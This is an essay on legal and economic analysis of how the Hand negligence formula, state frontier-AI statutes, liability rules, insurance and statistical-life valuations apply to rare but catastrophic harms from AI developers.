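# Low-probability catastrophic AI harms and the Hand formula

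## The Hand formula and the problem of rare catastrophe

The Hand formula is a test for negligence in American tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Under it, a defendant who skipped a precaution was negligent if the burden of that precaution (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, wrote it down in 1947 while deciding who should pay for a sunken barge. Economists who study law later adopted it as the classic statement of the idea that negligence depends on weighing burdens against risks.

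Courts have mostly applied the formula to familiar harms such as fires, skids and broken mooring lines. Advanced AI could cause much larger ones, such as a pandemic from a pathogen that a model helped someone design, or a system that escapes its operators' control. Such events could kill thousands or millions of people, conceivably everyone, and the chance that one developer's conduct will cause one is small, disputed or unknown. A court can apply the formula fairly easily when P and L are modest and roughly known, but it is much less clear what it should do when L is enormous and P is a guess.

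### Negligence and the element of breach

A plaintiff in a negligence suit has to establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less than reasonable care, and thereby caused a harm for which the law gives compensation. Fathom, an AI-policy organization, describes the duty as an obligation to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and notes that much risky conduct satisfies it. Driving at night is risky without being negligent, though driving far above the speed limit at night on a winding residential road may well be negligent. Under a limit on causation called scope of liability or proximate cause, a careless defendant is liable only for harms of the kind that made the conduct careless.

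The Hand formula tests only for breach. A company could fail it badly and still owe a plaintiff nothing if its carelessness did not cause that plaintiff's injury.

### The barge and the absent bargee

Hand (1947) accepted the trial judge's findings of fact in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour, and five other barges lay outside her, stretching into the river. To pull a barge out from the next pier, the crew of the tug *Carroll* had to cast off a line joining the rows of barges at the two piers. A deckhand and a harbormaster first checked and readjusted the mooring lines. After they cast off and the tug had backed away about seventy-five feet, the *Anna C*'s lines gave way. All six barges drifted downriver until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near her bottom. Tugs nearby had pumps that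 could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon, twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose.

The men from the tug had been careless with the lines. The court also had to decide whether the barge's owner, the Conners Company, had been careless in leaving her unattended, in which case it would have to bear part of the loss. Hand reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability (P) that the barge will break away, the gravity of the injury (L) if she does, and the burden (B) of adequate precautions. A storm or a crowded harbor raises the risk, but keeping someone aboard is a burden, and "the barge must not be the bargee's prison." Hand concluded that liability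 depends on whether B is less than P times L. The formula was therefore first used to judge the fault of a party seeking compensation.

Hand put no numbers into the formula, and his holding was narrow. He held that in a busy wartime harbor, in the short days of January, it was fair to require a bargee to be aboard during daylight working hours unless he had some excuse. Conners therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, and the tug company and the tug's charterer were each liable for a third.

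Hand described P as the chance that the barge would break away, yet he also found that the bargee could not have prevented this, since the men from the tug would have ignored any protest from him. The bargee could, however, have found the hole and called for help. The sensible comparison is therefore between the cost of keeping him aboard and the reduction in the chance of *sinking* that his presence would have brought, and that reduction is the P the formula needs. Feldman and Kim, who analyzed the case with game theory in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, likewise conclude that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the one in modern law and economics.

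### One untaken precaution at a time

*The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) illustrates the modern version of the Hand formula with a hypothetical railroad. Each year its trains have a 50% chance of starting a fire that destroys $200,000 worth of crops. The railroad could electrify its tracks or fit its engines with spark arresters.

| Precaution | Yearly cost (B) | Chance of fire | Expected fire loss | Expected loss avoided |
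|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Electrified tracks | $200,000 | 0% | $0 | $100,000 |
| Spark arresters | $35,000 | 30% | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The railroad is negligent for going without spark arresters, which cost $35,000 and avoid $40,000 of expected loss. It is not negligent for declining to electrify, even though electrification would have prevented every fire. If the cost of spark arresters rises to $50,000, the railroad may lawfully go without them as well. A judge who compared that $50,000 with the whole $100,000 of expected loss from fires would wrongly find negligence, because the arresters avoid only $40,000 of it. Similarly, a plaintiff suing an AI developer cannot compare the cost of a safety test with all the danger that a model poses. The plaintiff has to identify the test as the untaken precaution and show how much of the danger it would have removed.

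A plaintiff may argue for a bundle of precautions. In another version of Pandya's example, $50,000 arresters and a $15,000 water tank would each cost more than they save if used alone, but together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500. A defendant may count forgone profit as part of B. If a precaution would delay an AI company's release of a model for months, lost revenue could easily be the largest component.

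All of these quantities are assessed as of the time before the accident. Pandya uses the expected loss, regardless of what the plaintiff actually suffered. A disaster therefore doesn't prove that the defendant was careless, and a defendant who ran an unreasonable risk without causing harm was still careless, although nobody has an injury to sue over.

### Section 3 of the Restatement, and Hand's doubt

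No rule requires American courts to use Hand's algebra. Tort law is mostly state law, and judges often look for guidance to the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which Open Casebook's *The Fault Standard* reprints, defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. It lists three "primary factors": the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity of the harm, and the burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce the risk. These are Hand's variables, but the section does not require courts to multiply them, and the word "primary" leaves room for other factors. The older Restatement (Second), which courts still use, has a longer list that includes the number of people the risk is likely to hurt. That would give some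 support to a court that wanted to treat a mass-casualty risk as more than a large L.

Hand himself came to doubt that anyone could measure the quantities in his formula. Hand (1949), in *Moisan v. Loftus et al*, dealt with a passenger hurt when a truck skidded on ice near Lake Champlain. Vermont law let a guest in a vehicle recover only for "gross" or willful negligence. Hand stated an equation in which the care required equals the probability of injury times the possible injuries, but he wrote that only care can ever be estimated in figures, and often not even that. He argued that the possible injuries vary within limits nobody can fix even approximately, that the statistics needed to estimate probability are never available, and that probability itself changes with the severity of the injury. He concluded that "all such attempts are illusory" and, if useful at all, only direct attention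 to whichever factor may decide the case.

Scholars dispute how much of the formula survives that passage. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (2003), counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test during five decades as a federal judge, and none in which he used it to resolve negligence. Wright argues that Hand "essentially abandoned it" in 1949. Hand does seem to have given up on measuring the factors, but Wright's claim seems too strong otherwise. In the next lines of *Moisan*, Hand used the equation in the modest way he had just allowed. He reasoned that gross and ordinary negligence differ in the degree of risk, so probability was the factor to look at, and that the chance of this truck leaving the road that night was slight.

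If the numbers could not be estimated for a truck on an icy road, they are even harder to estimate for an AI catastrophe. The formula's more modest use, identifying the factor that decides a case, is more likely to carry over.

### Judge and jury

The court decides whether the defendant owed a duty, which is a question of law, and only then may a jury consider breach, as a decision reprinted in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* explains. In an old example of this arrangement, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer who had left a smoldering haystack near his neighbor's cottages, saying he would "chance it," complained that "ordinary prudence" was too vague a standard. Chief Justice Tindal replied that juries had always managed to apply it. According to Pandya, American courts today do not typically instruct jurors in the Hand formula. Lawyers argue from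 its three factors, and the jurors reach a verdict based on what a reasonable person would have done.

A judge may take the question away from the jury when the evidence could reasonably support only one answer. In *Moisan*, for example, the trial judge directed a verdict for the driver, and Hand's court affirmed because no jury could have found gross negligence on those facts.

*Washington v. Louisiana Power & Light* (1990) is closer to the present problem because the harm was grave and its probability small. A man died when he carried a radio antenna into an uninsulated 8,000-volt line across his backyard. A jury awarded damages to his children, an appeals court set the award aside, and the Supreme Court of Louisiana agreed that the jury had been plainly wrong. The man had nearly died the same way five years earlier and had been careful ever since, so a repeat was very unlikely. Insulating,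 burying or raising the line would have cost more than that slight risk justified. The court reached this result without assigning a number to P. The case shows that a low probability can defeat a claim even when the harm is death, but a case about one death is little guide to how a court would weigh an equally small chance of killing a city's population.

### Which AI harms count as catastrophic

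California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. The California and New York laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's conduct will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things in the incident:

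- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the same in substance. Older accounts of the act, such as a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq, give a different figure because they describe the original version, in which a "critical harm" began at 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026, and enforcement starts on January 1, 2027.

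Neither definition specifies a probability. The closest wording is "foreseeable and material." Both also cover a very wide range of losses, from an incident that kills 51 people to one that kills everyone alive, a death toll more than a hundred million times larger.

These statutes do not settle what care a developer owes to the people it might hurt. Only California's attorney general may sue for that state's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the property damage in the definition. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and its act gives injured people no right to sue under it. Both legislatures provided that the new duties add to existing law rather than replace it. Both also declared, in nonbinding legislative findings, that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional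 to the scale of the foreseeable risks," which is very nearly the Hand formula in words.

### Why ordinary negligence governs

That leaves the common law, which judges make case by case. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Many scholars would prefer strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove carelessness, but that is mostly a proposal. Products liability, parts of which are strict, might also apply, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. It is also hard to apply to harms that involve no sale, such as those from a model that a company uses only internally or that a thief copies from its servers, and these include several of the worst scenarios. Negligence covers any activity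 that poses a foreseeable risk of injury. California also has a negligence statute, section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* presents alongside section 3 of the Restatement.

There is little case law so far. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a negligence claim go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had become attached to a chatbot. The parties later settled. The suits Ramakrishnan lists concern harm to individuals, so they offer little guidance on mass death.

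Congress could change the law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would create a federal duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) found in late November that the main federal attempts to displace state AI laws had come from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The FRONTIER Act, pending in the House, would preserve generally applicable law, presumably including negligence.

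### Where rare catastrophe strains the test

The probability is hard to estimate because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a court would have to rely on expert judgment, including the developers' own published statements about risk. Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of liability discourages developers, who are best placed to find new dangers, from investigating and disclosing them. The loss is also hard to estimate, because officials have methods for pricing one expected death but no agreed method for pricing the end of a society. As L grows, the break-even probability (B divided by L) approaches zero, and a court must either demand almost any precaution that someone can connect to extinction or find a principled reason to disregard very small chances.

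Lawsuits also make the formula hard to apply. Nobody will be left to sue over human extinction, so a court can consider that risk only in a case about some smaller injury, and it is unclear whether a judge should count a catastrophe that the defendant risked but did not cause. If it does count, the court must also decide whether severe harm deserves more weight than multiplying its probability by its size would give it. Jurors without technical training will usually do the weighing, after something has gone wrong. Fathom already sympathizes with the juror who must decide whether an AI company chose its safety tests reasonably ten years earlier. Experiments with jurors give some idea of how people handle small chances of severe harm.

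## How expected value treats a tiny chance of a vast loss

The expected harm in the Hand formula is the average loss per occasion if the same risk arose many times over. If a court knows all the quantities, it can use that average to reach a definite answer even for a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with an AI developer that has $5 billion in assets and runs a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe that would do $200 billion in damage. The developer can cut the risk to 1% with a basic safety regime for $10 million, to 0.5% with an advanced regime for $50 million, or to 0.1% with a comprehensive regime for $200 million.

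### Three safety regimes, one step at a time

As with the railroad's spark arresters, the formula applies to each additional precaution separately.

| Step | Extra cost (B) | Risk reduction (P) | Expected harm prevented (P × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime to basic | $10 million | 1 percentage point | $2 billion |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | 0.5 points | $1 billion |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | 0.4 points | $800 million |

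Every step prevents more expected harm than it costs. A developer that stops at the advanced regime is therefore negligent, even though it has already removed three quarters of the risk.

The steps should be assessed separately because the early ones are so cheap that the total can look worthwhile even when a later step is not. Suppose the last step cost $1 billion instead of $150 million. The comprehensive regime as a whole would then cost $1.05 billion and prevent $3.8 billion of expected harm. But the advanced regime would prevent $3 billion of that harm for $50 million, so the last step would cost $1 billion and prevent only the remaining $800 million.

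The comprehensive regime still leaves a 0.1% risk, or $200 million in expected harm. If a further precaution would remove that risk entirely but cost more than $200 million, the developer could lawfully skip it.

### The break-even probability

Dividing both sides of the Hand formula by L gives an equivalent test, which requires a precaution when P is greater than B/L, the break-even probability. For the last step, the break-even probability is $150 million divided by $200 billion, or 0.075%. The step reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points, more than five times as much.

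This version of the test is useful when nobody knows P precisely, because a court has to decide only whether the risk reduction is above or below a certain figure. The figure falls in proportion as the loss grows. For a precaution that costs $150 million:

| Loss (L) | Break-even probability | As odds, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 15% | 1 in 7 |
| $200 billion | 0.075% | 1 in 1,300 |
| $1 trillion | 0.015% | 1 in 6,700 |
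| $5 trillion | 0.003% | 1 in 33,000 |
| $100 trillion | 0.00015% | 1 in 670,000 |

The loss in the top row is about the amount at which California's statute treats property damage as catastrophic. For a loss of that size, a plaintiff would have to show that the precaution lowered the risk by 15 percentage points. In the bottom row, a reduction of less than two in a million would be enough. If L can grow without limit, the required probability can shrink toward zero. Expected-value reasoning then leads to fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of a large enough loss outweighs any certain cost.

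### What the product hides

Under the formula, the last step is worth $800 million, the same as preventing a certain loss of $800 million, though the two cases differ in ways that matter to the people at risk. Pandya's railroad has a 50% chance of a fire every year, so over twenty years it will have about ten fires, and the average describes its losses fairly well. The developer's catastrophe either happens or does not, and the 0.4-point reduction will almost certainly make no difference. If it does, it will save $200 billion, not $800 million.

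The usual defense of averages is that courts decide many cases, so a rule that minimizes expected costs will minimize actual costs in the long run. That works for truck accidents and crop fires, where no single loss is large compared with the total. It is less persuasive when one event could outweigh all the others put together, or leave no later cases to average over. The size of the loss also matters in practice, because a company with $5 billion could pay for a certain loss of $800 million but not for a loss of $200 billion.

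An error in the probability also changes the expected loss more when the potential loss is larger. An error of a tenth of a percentage point changes the railroad's expected loss by $200 and the AI developer's by $200 million, which is more than the last step costs. If the developer's potential loss were $5 trillion, the same error would change its expected loss by $5 billion.

How much uncertainty about P matters depends on the precaution. The basic regime costs so little that it would be cost-justified even if the estimated risk reduction were 200 times too high. For the advanced regime, the estimate could be 25 times too high, and for the last step only a little over five times. A court could therefore be very unsure about P and still be confident that a developer should have taken the cheap precautions.

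Another reason the last step is more fragile is that its risk reduction is the difference between two estimates. If the risk under the advanced regime were 0.15% instead of 0.5%, the comprehensive regime would remove only 0.05 points, worth $100 million, and the developer could reasonably decline it. Experience would not reveal the mistake, because at either level of risk the most likely outcome is that no catastrophe occurs.

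### A loss larger than the defendant

So far L has been the whole $200 billion, as the test for breach requires, but the developer has only $5 billion to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes defendants who cannot pay the full damages they owe. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 liability as a possible $30,000 loss. Likewise, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because most of those losses would fall on others.

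In Shavell's model, a party that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), and the accident causes a loss L. Society does best when x plus p(x) times L is as small as possible. Under strict liability, a defendant that has assets y smaller than L and considers only its average result instead minimizes x plus p(x) times y, so its choice of care does not depend on how far L exceeds y.

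For Ramakrishnan's developer, the last step costs $150 million and reduces expected liability by $20 million (0.4% of $5 billion). The advanced regime isn't worth buying either, since it costs $40 million more than the basic one and saves $25 million. Under strict liability, the developer would stop at the basic regime and run a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten times the risk under the comprehensive regime. However large the catastrophe, the last step would be worth its cost to the developer only if it reduced the probability by at least 3 percentage points ($150 million divided by $5 billion).

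### Whether negligence gives better incentives

Ramakrishnan argues that courts should prefer negligence because a developer that takes enough care then owes nothing, even if an accident happens. Under strict liability, more care only makes an accident less likely. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a $1 trillion loss, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of a $5 trillion loss. Under strict liability the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either catastrophe would bankrupt it. Under negligence the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its executives that good safety practices offer some protection against ruin.

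Ramakrishnan claims that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes in the three-regime example. The arithmetic only partly supports this. The next table shows the developer's own expected cost in millions of dollars, which is the price of the regime plus the amount the developer can expect to pay out of its $5 billion.

| Regime | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court requires the advanced regime | Negligence, if the court requires the comprehensive regime |
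|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 200 | 200 |

If the court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer does best to buy it, though it would not buy it under strict liability. But a court that applied the Hand formula correctly would require the comprehensive regime. The developer's cheapest option would then be to buy the basic regime and be negligent, so the correct standard would produce less safety than a laxer one.

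No pattern of verdicts would make the comprehensive regime worth its price to the developer. Even if the developer spent nothing on safety and was certain to lose in court after a catastrophe, it would expect to lose $100 million, half the price of that regime. Shavell's model has the same implication, since negligence also fails in it when the defendant's assets are low enough. With these figures, an accurate negligence rule would induce the developer to take the last step only if it had at least $30 billion in assets, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. For that step, negligence therefore has an advantage only for developers with assets between those two figures.

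Real companies may be more careful than this, because their managers would lose more in a bankruptcy than the assets on the balance sheet. Ramakrishnan also cites research that found reputational damage deters companies more than the money they lose in lawsuits.

The advantage also depends, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, on how closely courts' judgments of reasonable care follow the reductions in risk. Suppose a jury would certainly find the developer negligent if the developer had only the basic regime, but might also do so if it had the advanced one. The developer would buy the advanced regime only if it thought the chance of being found negligent with that regime was below 40%. If jurors would find any developer negligent after a $200 billion disaster, negligence would give the same incentives as strict liability.

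The table assumes that a negligent developer pays for any catastrophe, even one that the missing precaution would not have prevented. If courts required proof that the precaution would have prevented the catastrophe, upgrading from the basic to the advanced regime would again cost $40 million and save only $25 million, and the advantage would disappear. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this causation requirement when the evidence of negligence is strong.

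Court errors can distort incentives even for defendants who can pay. Weil considers a $900 precaution that removes a 1% chance of a $100,000 injury in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. The precaution prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so a reasonable person would take it. But a self-interested defendant will take it only if it thinks a court is more than 90% likely to hold it liable for the injury. Weil doubts that courts are that accurate. He adds that small errors can instead lead defendants to take too much care, because a little extra protects them against a mistaken verdict.

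### The risks that victims keep

Weil's main criticism would apply even if courts made no mistakes. A defendant that has taken every cost-justified precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the victims bear the cost of every risk the court judges reasonable. The developer with the comprehensive regime imposes $200 million of expected harm on other people and pays for none of it. Weil regards this as a hidden subsidy that leads people to engage in too much risky activity and to choose riskier ways of doing it. Someone choosing between an SUV and a small car, for example, has little reason to consider that the SUV is more likely to kill a pedestrian.

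The amount of risk left with victims can grow with the size of the possible loss. Weil works out two hypothetical cases:

- If each additional $100 of care removes 1% of the remaining risk, the Hand formula leaves $10,000 of expected harm whether the possible injury is $20,000 or $50,000.
- If the returns to care diminish more sharply, the leftover grows. In Weil's figures a possible injury of $341 leaves $241 of expected harm, and one of $6,795 leaves $2,049.

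In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive regime is the most a developer can do, so the expected harm that remains under it grows in direct proportion to the loss. If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, a developer that adopted this regime would still leave the public with $5 billion of expected harm.

In principle, a court could ask whether the developer should have released the model at all. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts to ask only whether a company used well-established safety techniques, much as they ask whether a driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth making. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a jury would have little sympathy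 for a developer that released a dangerous model and then argued that nobody could have made it safer.

Ramakrishnan seems right that negligence law can reach a reckless decision to release a model, but that does not fully answer Weil. If the model is worth more than the $200 million of expected harm that remains under the comprehensive regime, releasing it is reasonable under the Hand formula, and the victims of a catastrophe would recover nothing.

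Ramakrishnan defends this result, arguing that AI models also benefit people who never pay the developer. If developers had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit, they might withhold useful capabilities. Weil answers that governments should subsidize the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be precise enough, because a developer with a general subsidy would still have reason to block each use that might lead to a lawsuit.

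When the loss is catastrophic, the choice between the two rules matters less than this dispute suggests. Under strict liability, the developer with the comprehensive regime could expect to pay 0.1% of its $5 billion, or $5 million, and other people would still bear $195 million of the $200 million in expected harm. Weil's criticism is strongest for losses that a developer can pay. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he accepts that courts cannot enforce an award for a catastrophe that bankrupts the defendant or stops the legal system from working, so he proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

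### Making the money available beforehand

Shavell discusses several ways to deal with defendants who cannot pay, including a government requirement that they carry insurance for the full loss. An insurer whose premium equaled the expected harm would charge the developer $1 billion under the advanced regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one. Including the cost of each regime, the developer would pay $1.05 billion or $400 million, so it would choose the comprehensive regime. It would not buy this insurance voluntarily. Because it has $5 billion in assets and a possible liability of $200 billion, 97.5% of its premium would cover losses that it would otherwise never have to pay.

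This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. Otherwise the premium is the same whatever the developer does, and in Shavell's model a fully insured defendant then takes no care. That is a serious problem for AI if insurers cannot judge whether a safety regime works. Insurers may also be unable to pay $200 billion. Weil would treat the lack of affordable coverage as a reason not to deploy a model, unless investors put up enough capital to cover the risk.

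The government could instead require a minimum level of assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a minimum of $37.5 billion would make the comprehensive regime worthwhile under strict liability, even though it is less than a fifth of the possible loss. However, such a rule may shut out smaller companies that ought to be allowed to operate, a drawback that *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2004) also identifies. The $37.5 billion minimum would exclude the developer with $5 billion, which could easily afford the $200 million regime and another $200 million for the expected harm that remained.

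Direct safety regulation does not depend on the developer's assets. A regulator could require the comprehensive regime before release, although Shavell points out that the developer would still not pay for the remaining risk. The regulator would also need to estimate how much each regime reduces the risk. Weil notes that every policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, and argues that a jury would at least have seen how one system failed, while a regulator has to decide before anything has gone wrong.

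## Putting a money value on mass death and extinction

The developer in Ramakrishnan's example knew that its catastrophe would cost $200 billion. A real court would have to estimate that figure, and for a mass-casualty event most of it would be the value of the lives lost.

### The value of a statistical life

When US agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they use the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one expected death. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death in the group, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

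Economists estimate these amounts from surveys and from choices that trade money against risk, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. EPA's default figure, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, comes from 21 studies of wages and five surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. For the Department of Health and Human Services, Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. Both departments raise their figures as prices and real incomes rise.

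Officials generally use one value for everyone, whatever their age, but in 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued people under 18 at twice the adult figure. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 because, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026), it relied on only four survey studies and would have halved the value of a life on a person's eighteenth birthday. With a single value, L depends only on how many people die. An analyst who counted years of life instead would get a lower L for a pandemic that killed mainly old people. Kearsley's central value for a year of life is $611,000 at a 3% discount rate.

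EPA has gone further and stopped putting a dollar value on some lives. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) traces the change to a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, in which EPA said it would stop monetizing health benefits while it considered other methods. EPA said its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" about fine particles and ozone, according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the federal method for pricing health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" in Carrier Management (2026). Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), which is critical of the approach, reports that EPA has since applied it to other pollutants. EPA also declined to monetize health benefits when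 it repealed limits on mercury from power plants. Environmental groups and a coalition of states are challenging that repeal in a federal appeals court, according to National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026).

Leaving a catastrophe out of the Hand formula is the same as valuing it at zero, which is far below the range of official estimates. An AI developer could borrow EPA's argument and say that a court should leave it out because it is too uncertain to price, but uncertainty about the value of a life is a reason to run the calculation with several values.

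### Wrongful-death damages

Courts use a different measure when they compensate families. Wrongful-death statutes mostly compensate survivors for lost financial support and, in many states, lost companionship. Most states award nothing for the value of the life to the person who died. Awards are therefore usually much lower than the value of a statistical life, especially when the person who died earned little. The federal compensation fund for the September 11, 2001 attacks, which used similar categories of loss, paid an average of about $2 million for each death.

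The choice of measure can decide a case. In 1973 Ford analysts estimated that preventing fuel-tank fires in rollovers would cost $11 per vehicle, or $137 million for 12.5 million vehicles, and would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued a death at about $200,000, a government figure made up mostly of lost earnings, and so put the total benefit at $49.5 million. At any value above roughly $690,000 per death, the improvement would have been worth its cost. Today's value of $14.2 million per death is equivalent to about $2 million in 1973 prices.

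American courts have no settled rule for which measure to use for L. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein's *Dollars and Death* (2005) criticized the gap between the value regulators assign to a statistical life and tort damages for a death, and argued that tort law should take account of the value people place on their own lives. Judges have been wary of the studies used to estimate that value. In *Mercado v. Ahmed* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let an economist use them to testify about an injured child's lost pleasure in living. That ruling concerned how much to pay a victim after an accident, not how to set L when deciding whether a defendant was negligent.

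For deciding breach, the value of a statistical life seems a better measure of L than wrongful-death damages. Under the Hand formula, a court judges a precaution as of the time before anyone has died, when the people at risk have an interest in staying alive as well as in leaving money to their families. Wrongful-death damages compensate survivors, so they can shrink as a disaster grows. If a pandemic kills parents and children together, fewer people are left to claim, and if it kills everyone, a court using these damages would have to set L at zero.

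### Ten million deaths

Suppose a precaution would make it less likely that someone could use a developer's model to design a pathogen that kills ten million people. At $14.2 million per death, the loss would be $142 trillion, nearly five times the yearly output of the United States. If the precaution costs $150 million, it breaks even when it lowers the probability of the pandemic by about one in a million. If it would lower the probability by one in 500,000, the expected harm prevented would be $284 million, and a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

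The formula multiplies the $142 trillion by a small probability, so the figure can be meaningful even though nobody could pay it. The precaution costs $15 for each of the ten million people at risk, and at the official value each of them would pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. This is the same sort of trade-off as in EPA's example. The value of a statistical life is therefore easier to defend when the chance of mass death is tiny than when it is high. Using it for such a small chance still requires some extrapolation, because the average risk of a fatal accident at work is around 1 in 30,000 a year, and the calculation assumes that people would pay proportionately less to remove a much smaller risk.

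The break-even probability does not depend very heavily on the value assigned to a life. It is about 2.3 in a million at the department's low value and 0.7 in a million at its high one. At $2 million per death, roughly what the September 11 fund paid, it is 7.5 in a million. Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by much more than these figures do.

### Whether deaths simply add up

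Multiplying by ten million assumes that the last death costs as much as the first. That is reasonable for the people who die, since a person's interest in avoiding a one-in-a-million risk does not depend on how many others face it. But deaths also harm survivors, and this harm may grow faster than the death toll. A society can replace the work of a few thousand people, but if it loses a third of its population, it may also lose its hospitals, power grid and government. EPA notes that people will often pay more for a reduction in risk that also protects others, which suggests that a value based on private choices may be too low for a danger that everyone shares.

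Other considerations point the opposite way. The value of a statistical life rises and falls with income, so survivors of a social collapse could pay less for further safety. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes cannot judge each one separately, because the cost of averting one leaves less to spend on the others. Averting any one of them might be worthwhile on its own, while averting all of them could be a mistake. A court judging one precaution by one company can mostly ignore this problem, since $150 million is too small to change what the country can afford.

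For a death toll short of extinction, the plain sum is probably too low, though no one knows by how much. Later sections cover people's insensitivity to the number of deaths and the case for giving extra weight to severe or irreversible harm.

Losses other than deaths are even harder to estimate. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts cannot yet list the ways advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, let alone use past events to price them. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The idea comes partly from the federal terrorism insurance program, which has required insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium over Atlanta. Such estimates could give a court evidence about property damage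 and lost business, but they would miss most of the value of the lives lost, because insurers estimate what they would have to pay out.

### When nobody is left to sue

Nobody could sue over extinction itself, but a court might still need to put a money value on it when deciding a case about a smaller injury. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes punitive damages based partly on the uninsurable risk that a near miss revealed, and a court would also need that value to set them.

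The largest uncertainty is whether to count people who would have lived later. People who never come into existence cannot sue in tort. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), the Supreme Court of Illinois let a child sue over a careless blood transfusion that her mother had received years before the child was conceived, but that child had been born. It is less clear that a court must ignore people who will never be born when it decides how much care was reasonable, but no court has had to consider the question for a whole species.

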